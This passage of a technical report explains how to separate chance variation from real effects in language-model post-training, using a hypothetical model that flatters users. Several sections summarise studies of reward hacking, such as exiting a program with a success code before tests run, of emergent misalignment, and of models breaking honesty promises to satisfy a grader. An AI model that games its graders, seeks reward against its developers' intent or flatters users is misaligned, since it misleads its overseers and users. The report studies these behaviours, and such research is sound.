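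A team should also repeat at least one run without changing any seed. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small reinforcement-learning project. It trained a language model to write one short piece of text that, when added to a prompt, helps a second model choose between answers based on different retrieved passages. Three runs used the same 1,939 training questions in different groupings and orders, with the trainer's seed fixed. Their average scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. A fourth run repeated the first with the same training file and scored 0.5333, a difference of 0.0010.

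The two figures are not quite comparable, because one is a standard deviation and the other is a single difference between two runs. The three reshuffled runs differed from each other by 0.0047, 0.0060 and 0.0107, so the two runs with the same seed were clearly closer. That might have been luck, because even if runs with the same seed varied as much as reshuffled ones, two of them would land within 0.0010 of each other about one time in ten. A few more repeats would show whether it was.

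Comparing an improvement with the wrong measure of noise can make it look much more certain than it is. Hsu and colleagues say their method's improvement is more than ten times the noisiest level of variation beneath it. The average improvement of 0.0191 is 19 times the difference between the two same-seed runs, but only about 3.5 times the standard deviation across data orders, which is the larger of the two. The improvement still looks real, since it appeared under all three data orders.

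If the same-seed difference is typical, data order mattered much more here than the leftover randomness did. But Summers and Dinneen found that rounding differences alone produced almost the full spread. The same-seed repeat in the newer study also included rounding differences and, more importantly, random sampling of the responses that the model learned from. The results may differ because 300 training steps gave small differences less time to grow than 500 passes through a set of images did. A team can't assume that a result from one training setup applies to its own.

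On some hardware, a same-seed run reproduces every parameter exactly, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The repeat then confirms that the seeds control everything, but it doesn't measure how fast small differences grow. To find that out, the team can change one parameter very slightly, as Summers and Dinneen did.

The company with the flattering model could reasonably test this by repeating post-training three times with the original seeds and five times with new data orders, measuring both flattery and accuracy in every run. If flattery varies about as much in both groups, data order has no detectable effect of its own, and the company can treat all the runs as repeats of the same recipe. If flattery varies much more in the reshuffled group, the company has reason to check which examples came late in the runs that produced the most flattering models.

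## Can changes within one run stand in for several runs?

Repeating post-training eight times takes eight times the compute, even if only the data order changes. Most training programs save checkpoints, so the company could, without any extra training, measure flattery in the last few dozen checkpoints of its one run and use their spread to estimate the spread between runs. This works if whatever makes runs differ also keeps changing within each run, but not if the runs diverge early and stay apart.

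### A fairness score that depends on the latest batches

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, make the best case for this shortcut. They trained a small network to predict from ten census answers whether a Californian earned more than $50,000, and checked whether its errors differed between men and women. Their main measure, average odds, is

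½(|ΔTPR| + |ΔFPR|).

ΔTPR is the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the network identifies, and ΔFPR is the gap in the share of other people it wrongly labels as high earners. If the gaps are 10 and 6 percentage points, the score is 8. A score of zero means the network's error rates are the same for men and women.

The researchers trained 50 networks with new initial parameters and new data orders, 50 with only new initial parameters, and 50 with only new data orders. After 300 passes through the data (epochs), fairness varied about as much with new orders alone as with both changes, and much less with new initial parameters alone. In the BERT and image-classifier experiments, by contrast, new initial parameters alone produced nearly the full spread in accuracy.

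The program reshuffled the data before every epoch, but runs with the same data seed had the same sequence of shuffles. From epoch 100 to epoch 300, the fairness scores of two such runs rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. For runs that shared only their initial parameters, the correlation was 0.04. Across the other datasets, fairness measures and training settings in the paper, sharing the data order gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.96, and sharing the initial parameters never gave more than 0.13.

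A constant gap between two runs doesn't affect their correlation, so 0.94 alone doesn't rule out one network being consistently less fair than another. The researchers tested the shortcut more directly by comparing the final scores of 200 separate runs with the scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The two distributions were close, with a largest gap of 0.07 between their cumulative curves (p = 0.712). With samples of this size, only a gap of about 0.14 or more would have been significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also misinterpret the p-value as the probability that both sets of scores came from the same distribution.

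The researchers also tried to find the fairest network. Searching 50 checkpoints from one run worked about as well as searching the final checkpoints of 50 runs, and required a fiftieth of the training.

### How one epoch can outweigh hundreds

Each epoch splits the training examples into 1,070 batches. A batch with many high-earning women pushes the network toward identifying more of them, and later batches with fewer such women partly reverse this. The network's fairness at the end of the epoch therefore depends mostly on the last few batches. The next shuffle puts different examples at the end, and the fairness score changes again. In one run of 3,000 epochs, the score never settled.

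High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and predictions for them were the least stable. After epoch 100, the share whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. Overall accuracy hardly moved, because changes in opposite directions cancel out over a large test set. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes similar cancellation between BERT models. Two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on 8% of answers, though their accuracies were only 0.1 percentage points apart.

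To test the effect of recent batches, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from 50 runs and trained each on the same sequence of batches. Longer sequences brought the fairness scores closer together, and one full epoch removed most of the spread. When the sequence came from the end of an epoch that had given another network an especially good score, all the checkpoints moved toward a good score. Sequences from the end of a bad epoch moved them toward a bad one. When the researchers instead picked batches at random from those epochs, the scores still converged, but not reliably on good or bad values.

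They then trained 50 of the already trained networks for one more epoch on the same examples, ordered so that the last batches had a chosen ratio of high-earning women to other women. At a ratio of one to one, the extra epoch improved fairness about as much as established methods for reducing bias. At one to three, it made fairness worse than in the original networks. Overall accuracy changed little except at extreme ratios. The company could test the timing of its 200 flattering examples in the same way, with one extra epoch instead of a new run.

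### Why language models may not behave this way

The network in these experiments had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and it trained at a fixed learning rate for 200 epochs after its accuracy had levelled off. Each epoch therefore presented the data in a new random order to a model that was no longer improving. Language model pretraining differs in several ways.

Most pretraining runs go through their text only once or a few times. A single pass uses only one data order, so its checkpoints can't show how the final model would have differed with another order. The score may also still be rising. If it rises 0.2 points per checkpoint, ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6 points even with no noise. A team can correct for this by fitting a line through the scores and measuring the spread around it.

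The learning rate usually falls toward the end of pretraining, which makes recent batches less important. As with the differences between runs described earlier, each step multiplies the effect of a past update by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is how strongly the loss curves upward. If ηh is 0.003, the effect of one batch shrinks to 4% over 1,070 steps, so one epoch replaces nearly all the effect of earlier batches. If the learning rate is a hundredth of that, 97% of the effect remains after the same number of steps.

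The lower learning rate also makes checkpoints from the same run differ less. Once the fluctuations settle, their variance is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so cutting η to a hundredth cuts their standard deviation to about a tenth. But differences between runs that arose earlier, at the higher rate, can remain.

Runs can also diverge early in training and stay apart. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches with no other randomness. Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to make the copies reach separate solutions, so that blending their parameters gave a higher loss than either copy had. The same change later in training had no such effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern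 with a change of about 0.0000001.

Networks that reach separate solutions may still behave alike, and Kwok and colleagues trained theirs to similar accuracy. But if the solutions differ in how much they flatter users, late checkpoints from one run show only one of them. Shallower networks were more stable in these experiments, which may help explain why initial parameters mattered so little for a network with one hidden layer. Pretrained networks were also far more stable than newly initialized ones, so the shortcut may be safer for post-training. However, their stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

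### Noisy benchmarks and unusual runs

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut on language models with one billion parameters. They trained ten models that differed in their initial parameters and ten that differed in data order, and evaluated checkpoints throughout training. For each benchmark, they compared the spread in scores between runs with the spread over the last checkpoints of a run.

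Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs that differed in initial parameters (R² = 0.82) or data order (R² = 0.86). Late fluctuation also tracked fluctuation over the whole run (R² = 0.95). The researchers recommend using late checkpoints to measure noise because the checkpoints of an ordinary run require no further training, while training the 20 models took 23,000 GPU hours.

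These correlations are across benchmarks, so they help a team decide which benchmarks to trust. They don't show how large the spread between runs is, because R² would be the same if that spread were ten times the spread between checkpoints on every benchmark, or a tenth of it.

The researchers' method of measuring variation between runs also makes some correlation inevitable. They averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints, which removes most of the late fluctuation. But if the runs had no lasting differences and the checkpoints were independent, those averages would still have a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 22%, of the standard deviation between checkpoints. This ratio would be the same on every benchmark, so the two measures would still be strongly correlated. To convert one spread into the other, a team needs their ratio for the behaviour it cares about, which it can estimate only by training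 several models.

Even the late fluctuation takes many checkpoints to measure well. Heineman and colleagues found that, for 34 of 39 benchmarks, the estimate from 20 checkpoints was usually within 20% of the one from 30. But they drew the 20 from the same 30, which makes the agreement look better than it would with new checkpoints. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation has about a 78% chance of being within 20% of the true value. Neighbouring checkpoints often resemble each other, which lowers that chance.

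Averaging late checkpoints is still useful for comparing models. The researchers used pairs of 60-million-parameter models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better one-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on 30 benchmarks. Averaging the final checkpoints at both sizes raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. They point out that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise.

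### A steady run far from its siblings

Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that variation between checkpoints cannot support a claim about seeds. Verma distinguishes the spread between independent runs from the movement between steps of one run and from the uncertainty due to a limited test set, and argues that a team can work out how many seeds it needs only from the spread between runs.

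This is compatible with the fairness experiments. Write the score of a checkpoint as

μ + d + w,

where μ is the recipe's average, d is a shift that lasts through the late part of a run, and w is the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. Checkpoints of one run share d, just as partial reruns share the upstream shift, so their variance is only σ_w², compared with σ_d² + σ_w² between separate runs. In the census experiments σ_d was apparently close to zero, so one run was enough. Verma's warning applies whenever σ_d is large or unknown.

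Suppose the company repeats post-training five times and measures the percentage of flattering responses at the last five checkpoints of each run.

| Run | Last five checkpoints | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41, 42, 41, 40, 41 | 41 | 0.7 |
| B | 30, 29, 31, 30, 30 | 30 | 0.7 |
| C | 33, 33, 34, 32, 33 | 33 | 0.7 |
| D | 27, 26, 27, 28, 27 | 27 | 0.7 |
| E | 34, 35, 33, 34, 34 | 34 | 0.7 |

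If the company had done only run A, it might report a flattery rate of 41% with a standard error of 0.3 points. The other four runs average 31%. The five runs' averages have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, more than seven times the spread within any run, and the company couldn't have found this by testing more checkpoints of run A. Real runs can also differ from the rest of their group, as the two outliers in *PolyPythias* did.

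The pretraining seed can also have a lasting effect on a language model's fairness. Comparing late checkpoints from fine-tuning one of the MultiBERTs would not have revealed this part of its gender bias, because those checkpoints all share the same pretraining seed.

Verma accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as the share of tokens drafted by EAGLE-3, a method for speeding up generation, that a large model accepts. This share varied little between prompts and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across sampling temperatures, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 points either way. In the book, Verma doesn't extend this reasoning to a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning or to a claim that a method is stable across runs.

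Some of the variation between checkpoints comes from noise in testing. When Reveron-Fonseca retested finished agents, this noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in final success for one architecture and 37% for the other. The company can estimate its own testing noise by testing one checkpoint several times, then subtract that variance from the variance between checkpoints.

Checkpoints can still show that a finding is fragile. If flattery swings between 25% and 45% late in a run, the final checkpoint's rate is partly luck, and the company should not base an explanation on it. But even if flattery stays at 41%, the company doesn't know what another run would produce.

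As a middle option between reading old checkpoints and repeating a whole stage, the company could return to a checkpoint 90% of the way through post-training and finish the run five times, each with a different data order. This takes half the compute of one complete run, and each branch produces a finished model that has gone through the full learning-rate schedule. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* similarly finished a run three times on different data. The average score barely changed, but results on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Like late checkpoints, the branches share any shift that arose in the first 90% of the run.

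The company needs at least a few complete repeats of post-training to find out whether that shift matters. If there were no lasting differences between runs and checkpoints were independent, the variance between the run averages in the table would be about 0.5/5, or 0.1, but it is 27.5. A ratio of observed to expected variance near one would suggest that checkpoints could replace further repeats of that stage, though an estimate from only a few runs would be rough.

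## What does changing the mix of RL environments test?

Changing the mix of RL environments changes the training recipe, unlike using new seeds, reshuffling the data or branching from a late checkpoint. Researchers can therefore use a new mix to find out what causes a behaviour, but not to measure how much the behaviour varies by chance.

Suppose the company trains its model in four environments, with 40% of episodes (attempts at a task) in coding, 30% in mathematics, 20% in conversation and 10% in tool use. It then trains one policy on each of three other mixes, and these policies flatter users in 28%, 34% and 41% of test conversations. The standard deviation of these rates is 6.5 percentage points, but it doesn't estimate a variance component, because the company chose the mixes. More extreme mixes would probably have given a larger standard deviation. If the company instead drew each run's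 environments at random from a large pool, the standard deviation would at least describe variation across that pool.

Chance also affects the three rates, sometimes a lot, even when the environments stay the same. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times and let it set its own reward by rating each of its answers from 0 to 9. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One policy became a Party loyalist, another claimed human-like feelings, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. In 30 of the runs, the request for a rating mentioned that the model was in training. With only one run with that wording and one without, Zhong could easily have blamed the wording for a difference that came from chance. Ordinary graders probably produce less variation, because a policy can't change what they reward.

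### Four ways to change the mix

The table lists four designs. In each of them, something besides the intended change also moves.

| Design | What it tests | What to hold constant | What moves anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an environment | Whether the behaviour needs it | Total steps, or episodes in each remaining environment | The run's length or the other environments' training |
| Change its share | How the behaviour depends on the amount of training there | Total steps, difficulty and the proportions among the others | Every other share |
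| Repair its grader | Whether a fault in the grader matters | Prompts, shares, order and total steps | How often responses succeed |
| Replace it with a similar task | Whether the behaviour depends on those particular tasks | Share, total steps and difficulty | Topics and wording |

If the company removes conversation from a run of 100,000 episodes but keeps the run's length, the other environments each get a quarter more training. Coding grows from 40,000 episodes to 50,000, mathematics from 30,000 to 37,500 and tool use from 10,000 to 12,500. A fall in flattery could then come from the missing conversations or from the extra practice elsewhere. The company could instead stop at 80,000 episodes, which leaves the other environments' totals unchanged. But the policy would get a fifth fewer updates, and might flatter less only because it had moved less far from the reference policy. No single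 run can keep both its length and the other environments' totals constant, so it's worth training both versions.

With GRPO, the company can instead keep the conversation prompts but give every response to them the same score. The policy then learns nothing from them, while the other environments keep their episodes and timing. This fails if the training program replaces prompts whose responses all get the same score, as some do. A KL penalty would still act on the conversation responses, and an optimiser that rescales its updates could give the remaining environments more weight.

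Shares always add up to 100%, so no experiment can change only one. If an environment's share goes from s to s′ and the others keep their proportions, each of the others is multiplied by

(1 − s′)/(1 − s).

Doubling conversation from 20% to 40% cuts the other shares by a quarter, to 30% for coding, 22.5% for mathematics and 7.5% for tool use. To find out which change matters, the company could take all 20 percentage points from coding in one set of runs and from mathematics in another. If flattery rises by the same amount in both, the additional conversation is the likely cause. The company also needs enough new prompts, because giving a small environment a larger share of training means repeating its prompts.

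Repairing a grader usually gives the cleanest comparison, since the policy sees the same prompts in the same order. But a stricter grader rewards fewer responses, which can slow learning. The company should therefore report how often the reference policy succeeds under each grader.

Difficulty matters most when the company replaces one task with another, because GRPO needs groups of responses with unequal scores. With a yes-or-no reward and 16 responses per prompt, a task that the policy solves half the time almost always produces such a group. A task that it solves 2% of the time produces one only about 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Replacing the easier task with the harder one would leave that share of the prompts unchanged but remove most of its influence on training.

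### A drop of four points

Suppose that flattery is 34% in a run with the conversation environment and 30% in a run without it, and that runs of the same mix have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the two runs then has a standard error of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. Even if the environment had no effect, two runs would differ by at least 4 points about 35% of the time.

With five runs of each mix, the standard error falls to 1.9. If the averages still differ by 4 points, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 8.4, which includes zero. With eight runs of each, the interval is 0.8 to 7.2, so the company could be fairly confident that the mixes differ, though not by how much.

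These figures assume that the company knows the standard deviation. Two runs of the original mix are too few to estimate it well. If they are 3 points apart, the estimated standard deviation is 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 68 points, assuming a normal distribution.

Showing that two mixes give different results doesn't explain why. Suppose the company also trains eight policies without conversation, stopping at 80,000 episodes, and their flattery rate averages 33%. Then removing conversation while keeping training on the other environments the same lowered flattery by 1 point, and the extra 20,000 episodes on other tasks lowered it by 3 more. The company might have expected removing conversation to have the larger effect. But the 3-point drop is only twice its standard error of 1.5 points, so the explanation would still be tentative.

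### A few levels that separate two goals

An environment can have far more influence than its share of the training mix suggests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

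They then trained a series of agents, randomizing the coin's position in a different share of levels for each. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly improved how well the agents pursued the coin, and larger shares helped more. At the 2% share, an agent that only ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, but that was apparently enough incentive to learn the intended goal.

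The design works well because the two kinds of level differ only in where the coin is. The researchers also counted failures to play well, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from cases where it pursued the wrong goal by skipping the coin and reaching the end. The company needs a similar check on its policies' general performance, because a policy that no longer gives coherent answers may flatter less without being more honest.

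How much variety an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues had agents look for cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarging that region. Agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. But when *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level.

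Langosco and colleagues found the wrong goals consistently across several training seeds, but they used small networks playing simple games, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about language models. It is still a reason not to drop a small environment on the assumption that it can't matter. If 2% of the company's episodes contain a user's mistaken claim and reward the policy for correcting it, those may be the only episodes in which flattery and usefulness conflict.

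### Turning off the opportunity to cheat

More recently, researchers have studied whether learning to cheat in one environment makes a model behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit faulty graders in Anthropic's production coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly, because they don't have Anthropic's environments or models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models.

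The models trained on programming problems that allowed three ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. The control used the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, which this report calls a repaired grader. Removing the coding environment would have been a worse control, because the models would also have missed the legitimate coding practice.

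In one version of the experiment, the models learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts, before reinforcement learning began. The researchers trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, using two seeds for each. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat, so only four of the eight runs could provide evidence about the effects of cheating. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The smaller one was even more misaligned, but its control had also drifted toward misalignment, so the researchers could not attribute the whole change to cheating.

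The results depended heavily on the seed. On Frame Colleague, the test that produced the most misalignment, the smaller Olmo model behaved badly 65% of the time with the first seed and 39% with the second. Averaged over the other five tests, the first seed had the lower rate, 2.4% against 4.2%. In another version, which the researchers ran by accident, the models' prompts also contained hints about the cheats, and the rates on Frame Colleague were 44% and 71%. A team that had run only the first seed would have concluded that hints reduced misbehaviour by 21 points, while a team that had run only the second would have concluded that they increased it by 32.

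Two other details complicate the comparison with the control. In a version with hints but no synthetic documents, Golechha and colleagues tried three KL penalties, including zero, but gave the control a penalty of 0.02. The cheating runs with other penalties therefore differ from the control in more than the cheats, and the penalty seemed to matter, since the researchers saw more misalignment without one. They also tested most models at a checkpoint they picked just after cheating peaked. A control that never cheats has no such peak, so this rule can't ensure that the control and the cheating model have had the same amount of training.

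Some cheating models became misaligned, but not consistently across models or tests. This doesn't refute the Anthropic result, since the models, environments and training data all differed. Training on synthetic documents made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, which Golechha and colleagues say did not happen in the original study. Repairing the grader can't undo that kind of change, because it is already in the starting policy.

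### Changing the tests and repeating the seeds

*Correctness vs Efficiency*, the coding study mentioned earlier, shows how to combine a design change with new seeds. Its reward was 1 if a program passed every test whose input was shorter than a set limit. The limit took six values, from 100 characters to unlimited, and the grader with the 100-character limit accepted slow programs that would fail on large inputs. Within each set-up, every policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same problems.

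The main experiment trained 24 policies, one for each limit in each of four set-ups. Three set-ups used a 32-billion-parameter model, which reasoned without tools in one, used Python in another and worked in a terminal in the third. The fourth used a seven-billion-parameter model without tools. The researchers then checked the pattern with more seeds at both model sizes.

On hard problems, fewer programs ran out of time or memory under stricter graders, but wrong answers rose by almost as much, so the share of problems solved hardly changed. A team that tracked only this share would have concluded that the grader made no difference. The larger of the two models showed this trade-off only on hard problems, while the smaller one showed it on medium problems too, so the effect seems to depend on how difficult a problem is for the model.

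A slow program can also contain a hidden bug, which makes the two kinds of failure hard to separate. The researchers therefore reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model assess those that still didn't finish. They reclassified 5% to 32% of these failures as wrong answers, but the trade-off remained.

The paper also reports the effect of replacing one training set with a similar one. Policies trained on the original set ran out of time or memory on 28.9% of hard problems, compared with 15.8% for policies trained on its successor. The original set had more tests, but they rarely used large inputs. The two sets differed in other ways too, so showing that input size was responsible required the experiment with six limits, which changed only which tests counted.

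The company could copy this design by training with its original conversation grader and a repaired one, using three seeds per grader at each of two model sizes. The 12 runs would show whether the repair has a similar effect at both sizes. They would also give a better estimate of chance variation than six runs at one size, if that variation is similar at both sizes.

The company may not need to train policies at intermediate settings. When the researchers averaged the parameters of a policy trained with a loose grader and one trained with a strict grader, in varying proportions, the resulting models reproduced the trade-off found in the separately trained policies. The company could likewise average policies trained on 10% and 40% conversation to estimate what training on 20% would give. It would have to train at least one policy at 20% to check the estimate, because the paper varied the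 grader, not the share of conversation. Random variation in the two original runs would also carry over to the averaged models.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Measurements of the starting policy can suggest which environments are worth changing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward plays the part of reproductive success. If a fraction p of the responses flatter and these score g points higher on average, the covariance is

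p(1 − p)g.

It is zero when no response flatters, even if the grader would score flattery highly. In a small simulated problem where the researchers could calculate every quantity exactly, the equation closely tracked the trait's level during GRPO training.

To apply this to a mix, the company can multiply each environment's covariance by its share. Suppose the reference policy flatters in 30% of conversation responses and 2% of coding responses, and both graders score flattery 0.5 points higher. Conversation, at 20% of the mix, contributes 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.021. Coding, at 40%, contributes 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5, or about 0.004, less than a fifth as much despite having twice the share. The calculation applies only to the start of training and assumes that a habit learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. It can help the company choose which environment to remove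 first, but it can't replace the experiment.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a related prediction that combines how common a behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning with the advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, the predicted rate of increase is proportional to the standard deviation of scores within each group of responses. After fitting one constant on a single run, the researchers predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 post-training runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, which leaves about 38% of the variance unexplained, though some of that may be chance. Some of the runs changed the reward function, so the 318 runs are not all repeats of one recipe.

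### Does a more varied mix encourage reward-seeking?

Adding environments is a common way to keep a policy from learning a trick that works in only one of them. Some researchers expect it to encourage a different problem, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even when its developers or users want something else.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If a company trains a model for 10,000 steps on one environment, the model can practise a trick specific to that environment for all 10,000. If the company spreads the same steps evenly over 100 environments,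 the model can practise each local trick for only 100 steps, but it can still practise a strategy that works everywhere for all 10,000. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training pipelines, but evidence that it describes how traits change doesn't by itself show that variety causes reward-seeking.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, analyzes a simpler version of the idea. In its model, a response either reasons about the reward (reward-seeking) or relies on task-specific skills. Both approaches can eventually solve every task, and each improves faster the more the policy uses it. Progress in one environment partly transfers to similar ones. Reward-seeking can take over a single environment if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. With more environments, it can take over even if the policy uses it less often at the start.

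All of this comes from simulation, not from training a language model. The result also depends on assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post acknowledges that other assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the reward. It proposes testing the theory by training language models on single environments and then on larger sets of environments.

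The best-known experiment on reward-seeking varied the amount of training, not the mix of environments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

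At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in programming style. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

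Each rate in the promise experiment comes from about 300 responses, so sampling error is small. But the checkpoints all come from one run, so the error bars don't include variation between runs. The experiment also used only that run's environments, so it doesn't test whether their variety caused the increase.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted this version's behaviour by 86 points and the unmodified model's by 33. This comparison is closer to a change of environment, but it doesn't include a model given the same extra training with a sound grader, so part of the difference could come from the training itself.

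*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the main finding on Olmo 3 by applying the method to published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in their environments, amount of training and much else, so the failure doesn't show which difference matters.

If the prediction is right, the remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in the middle penalises an agent that only runs right. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a policy whose goal is to please its grader can score as well as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend. As long as the graders reward the intended behaviour, adding environments doesn't distinguish the two policies.

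The company could test the prediction by training policies on one, four and 16 environments for the same total number of steps, with several seeds for each number of environments. It could then measure reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues did. Since more environments would mean fewer steps in each, it would also need runs that hold the steps per environment constant. Each run should draw its environments at random from the same pool, so that the result doesn't depend on which environments were chosen.

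Even then, a larger set is more likely to include a faulty grader. If one in 20 environments has a faulty grader, a policy trained on a single environment has a 5% chance of being trained with one, while a policy trained on 16 has a 56% chance of being trained with at least one. The larger sets could therefore produce more reward-seeking because of those faults rather than their variety. To separate the two effects, the company would have to check the graders first, or give every policy the same share of training on environments with known faults.

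## What does each substitute cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Comparing policies trained on one, four and 16 environments takes 15 reinforcement-learning runs, even with only five seeds for each number of environments. The substitutes differ in cost by a factor of more than a million, so a budget too small to complete one experiment can cover hundreds of another. The best way to divide a budget depends on these costs and on which stage causes most of the variation.

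### What one repeat costs

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to train language models, mainly to solve mathematics problems. With an eight-billion-parameter model, each run took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours in their early comparisons of training methods and 16,000 in later ones. Their longest run took 100,000. They note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, used 100,000 GPU-hours for that stage, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million.

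The compute needed for the lightest substitutes is easy to estimate. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the peak speed of an H800 processor as 989 trillion operations per second. The group assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of that peak and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently. The estimates in the table are for an eight-billion-parameter model and 500-token responses, at 25% of peak speed for scoring and training and 5% for sampling.

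| Substitute | What the team has to do | Cost in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score existing outputs | Run another reward model over 48,000 saved responses | 0.5 (estimate) |
| Best-of-16 | Sample 16 responses to each of 3,000 prompts once, then score them with each reward model | 2, plus 0.5 per reward model (estimate) |
| New reward model and policy | Train on 22,000 comparisons, then repeat reinforcement learning | 1 for the reward model (estimate); 576 for the policy in Chandna and colleagues' corrected setup |
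| Reshuffled fine-tuning | Repeat fine-tuning and every later stage | 0.2 for the small supervised models of Bouthillier and colleagues |
| Changed environment mix | Repeat reinforcement learning for each mix | 3,500 to 16,000, if each run is like those of Khatri and colleagues |
| New pretraining run | Repeat pretraining, then every later stage | 1,150 for Heineman and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models; 2.7 million for R1-Zero's base model, both before post-training |

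These figures come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Still, training a new reward model clearly takes very little compute compared with the policy run that uses it. Sharing a training stage across runs also saves a lot of compute. Eisenstein and colleagues needed only 15 pretraining runs for their 225 reward models, because they trained 15 reward models from each pretrained model. All the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues took about eight GPU-years (70,000 GPU-hours), less than the longest single run by Khatri and colleagues.

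Most researchers could not come close to repeating the full training of a leading commercial model. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. At 25% of an H800's peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 110 million GPU-hours.

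### Dividing a budget between two stages

Suppose a team makes a upstream draws (new reward models, say, or new pretraining runs) and repeats the later stage b times from each. If an upstream draw costs c_A and a later run costs c_B, the total cost is

a(c_A + b·c_B),

and the average over all the runs has variance

σ_A²/a + σ_B²/(ab).

Multiplying the two gives

σ_A²c_A + σ_B²c_B + b·σ_A²c_B + σ_B²c_A/b.

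The number of upstream draws, a, has cancelled out, so the best b is the same for any budget. It minimises the last two terms, which happens when they are equal:

b* = √((c_A/c_B)(σ_B²/σ_A²)).

The team should make more later runs per upstream draw when upstream draws are expensive or when most of the variation comes from the later stage.

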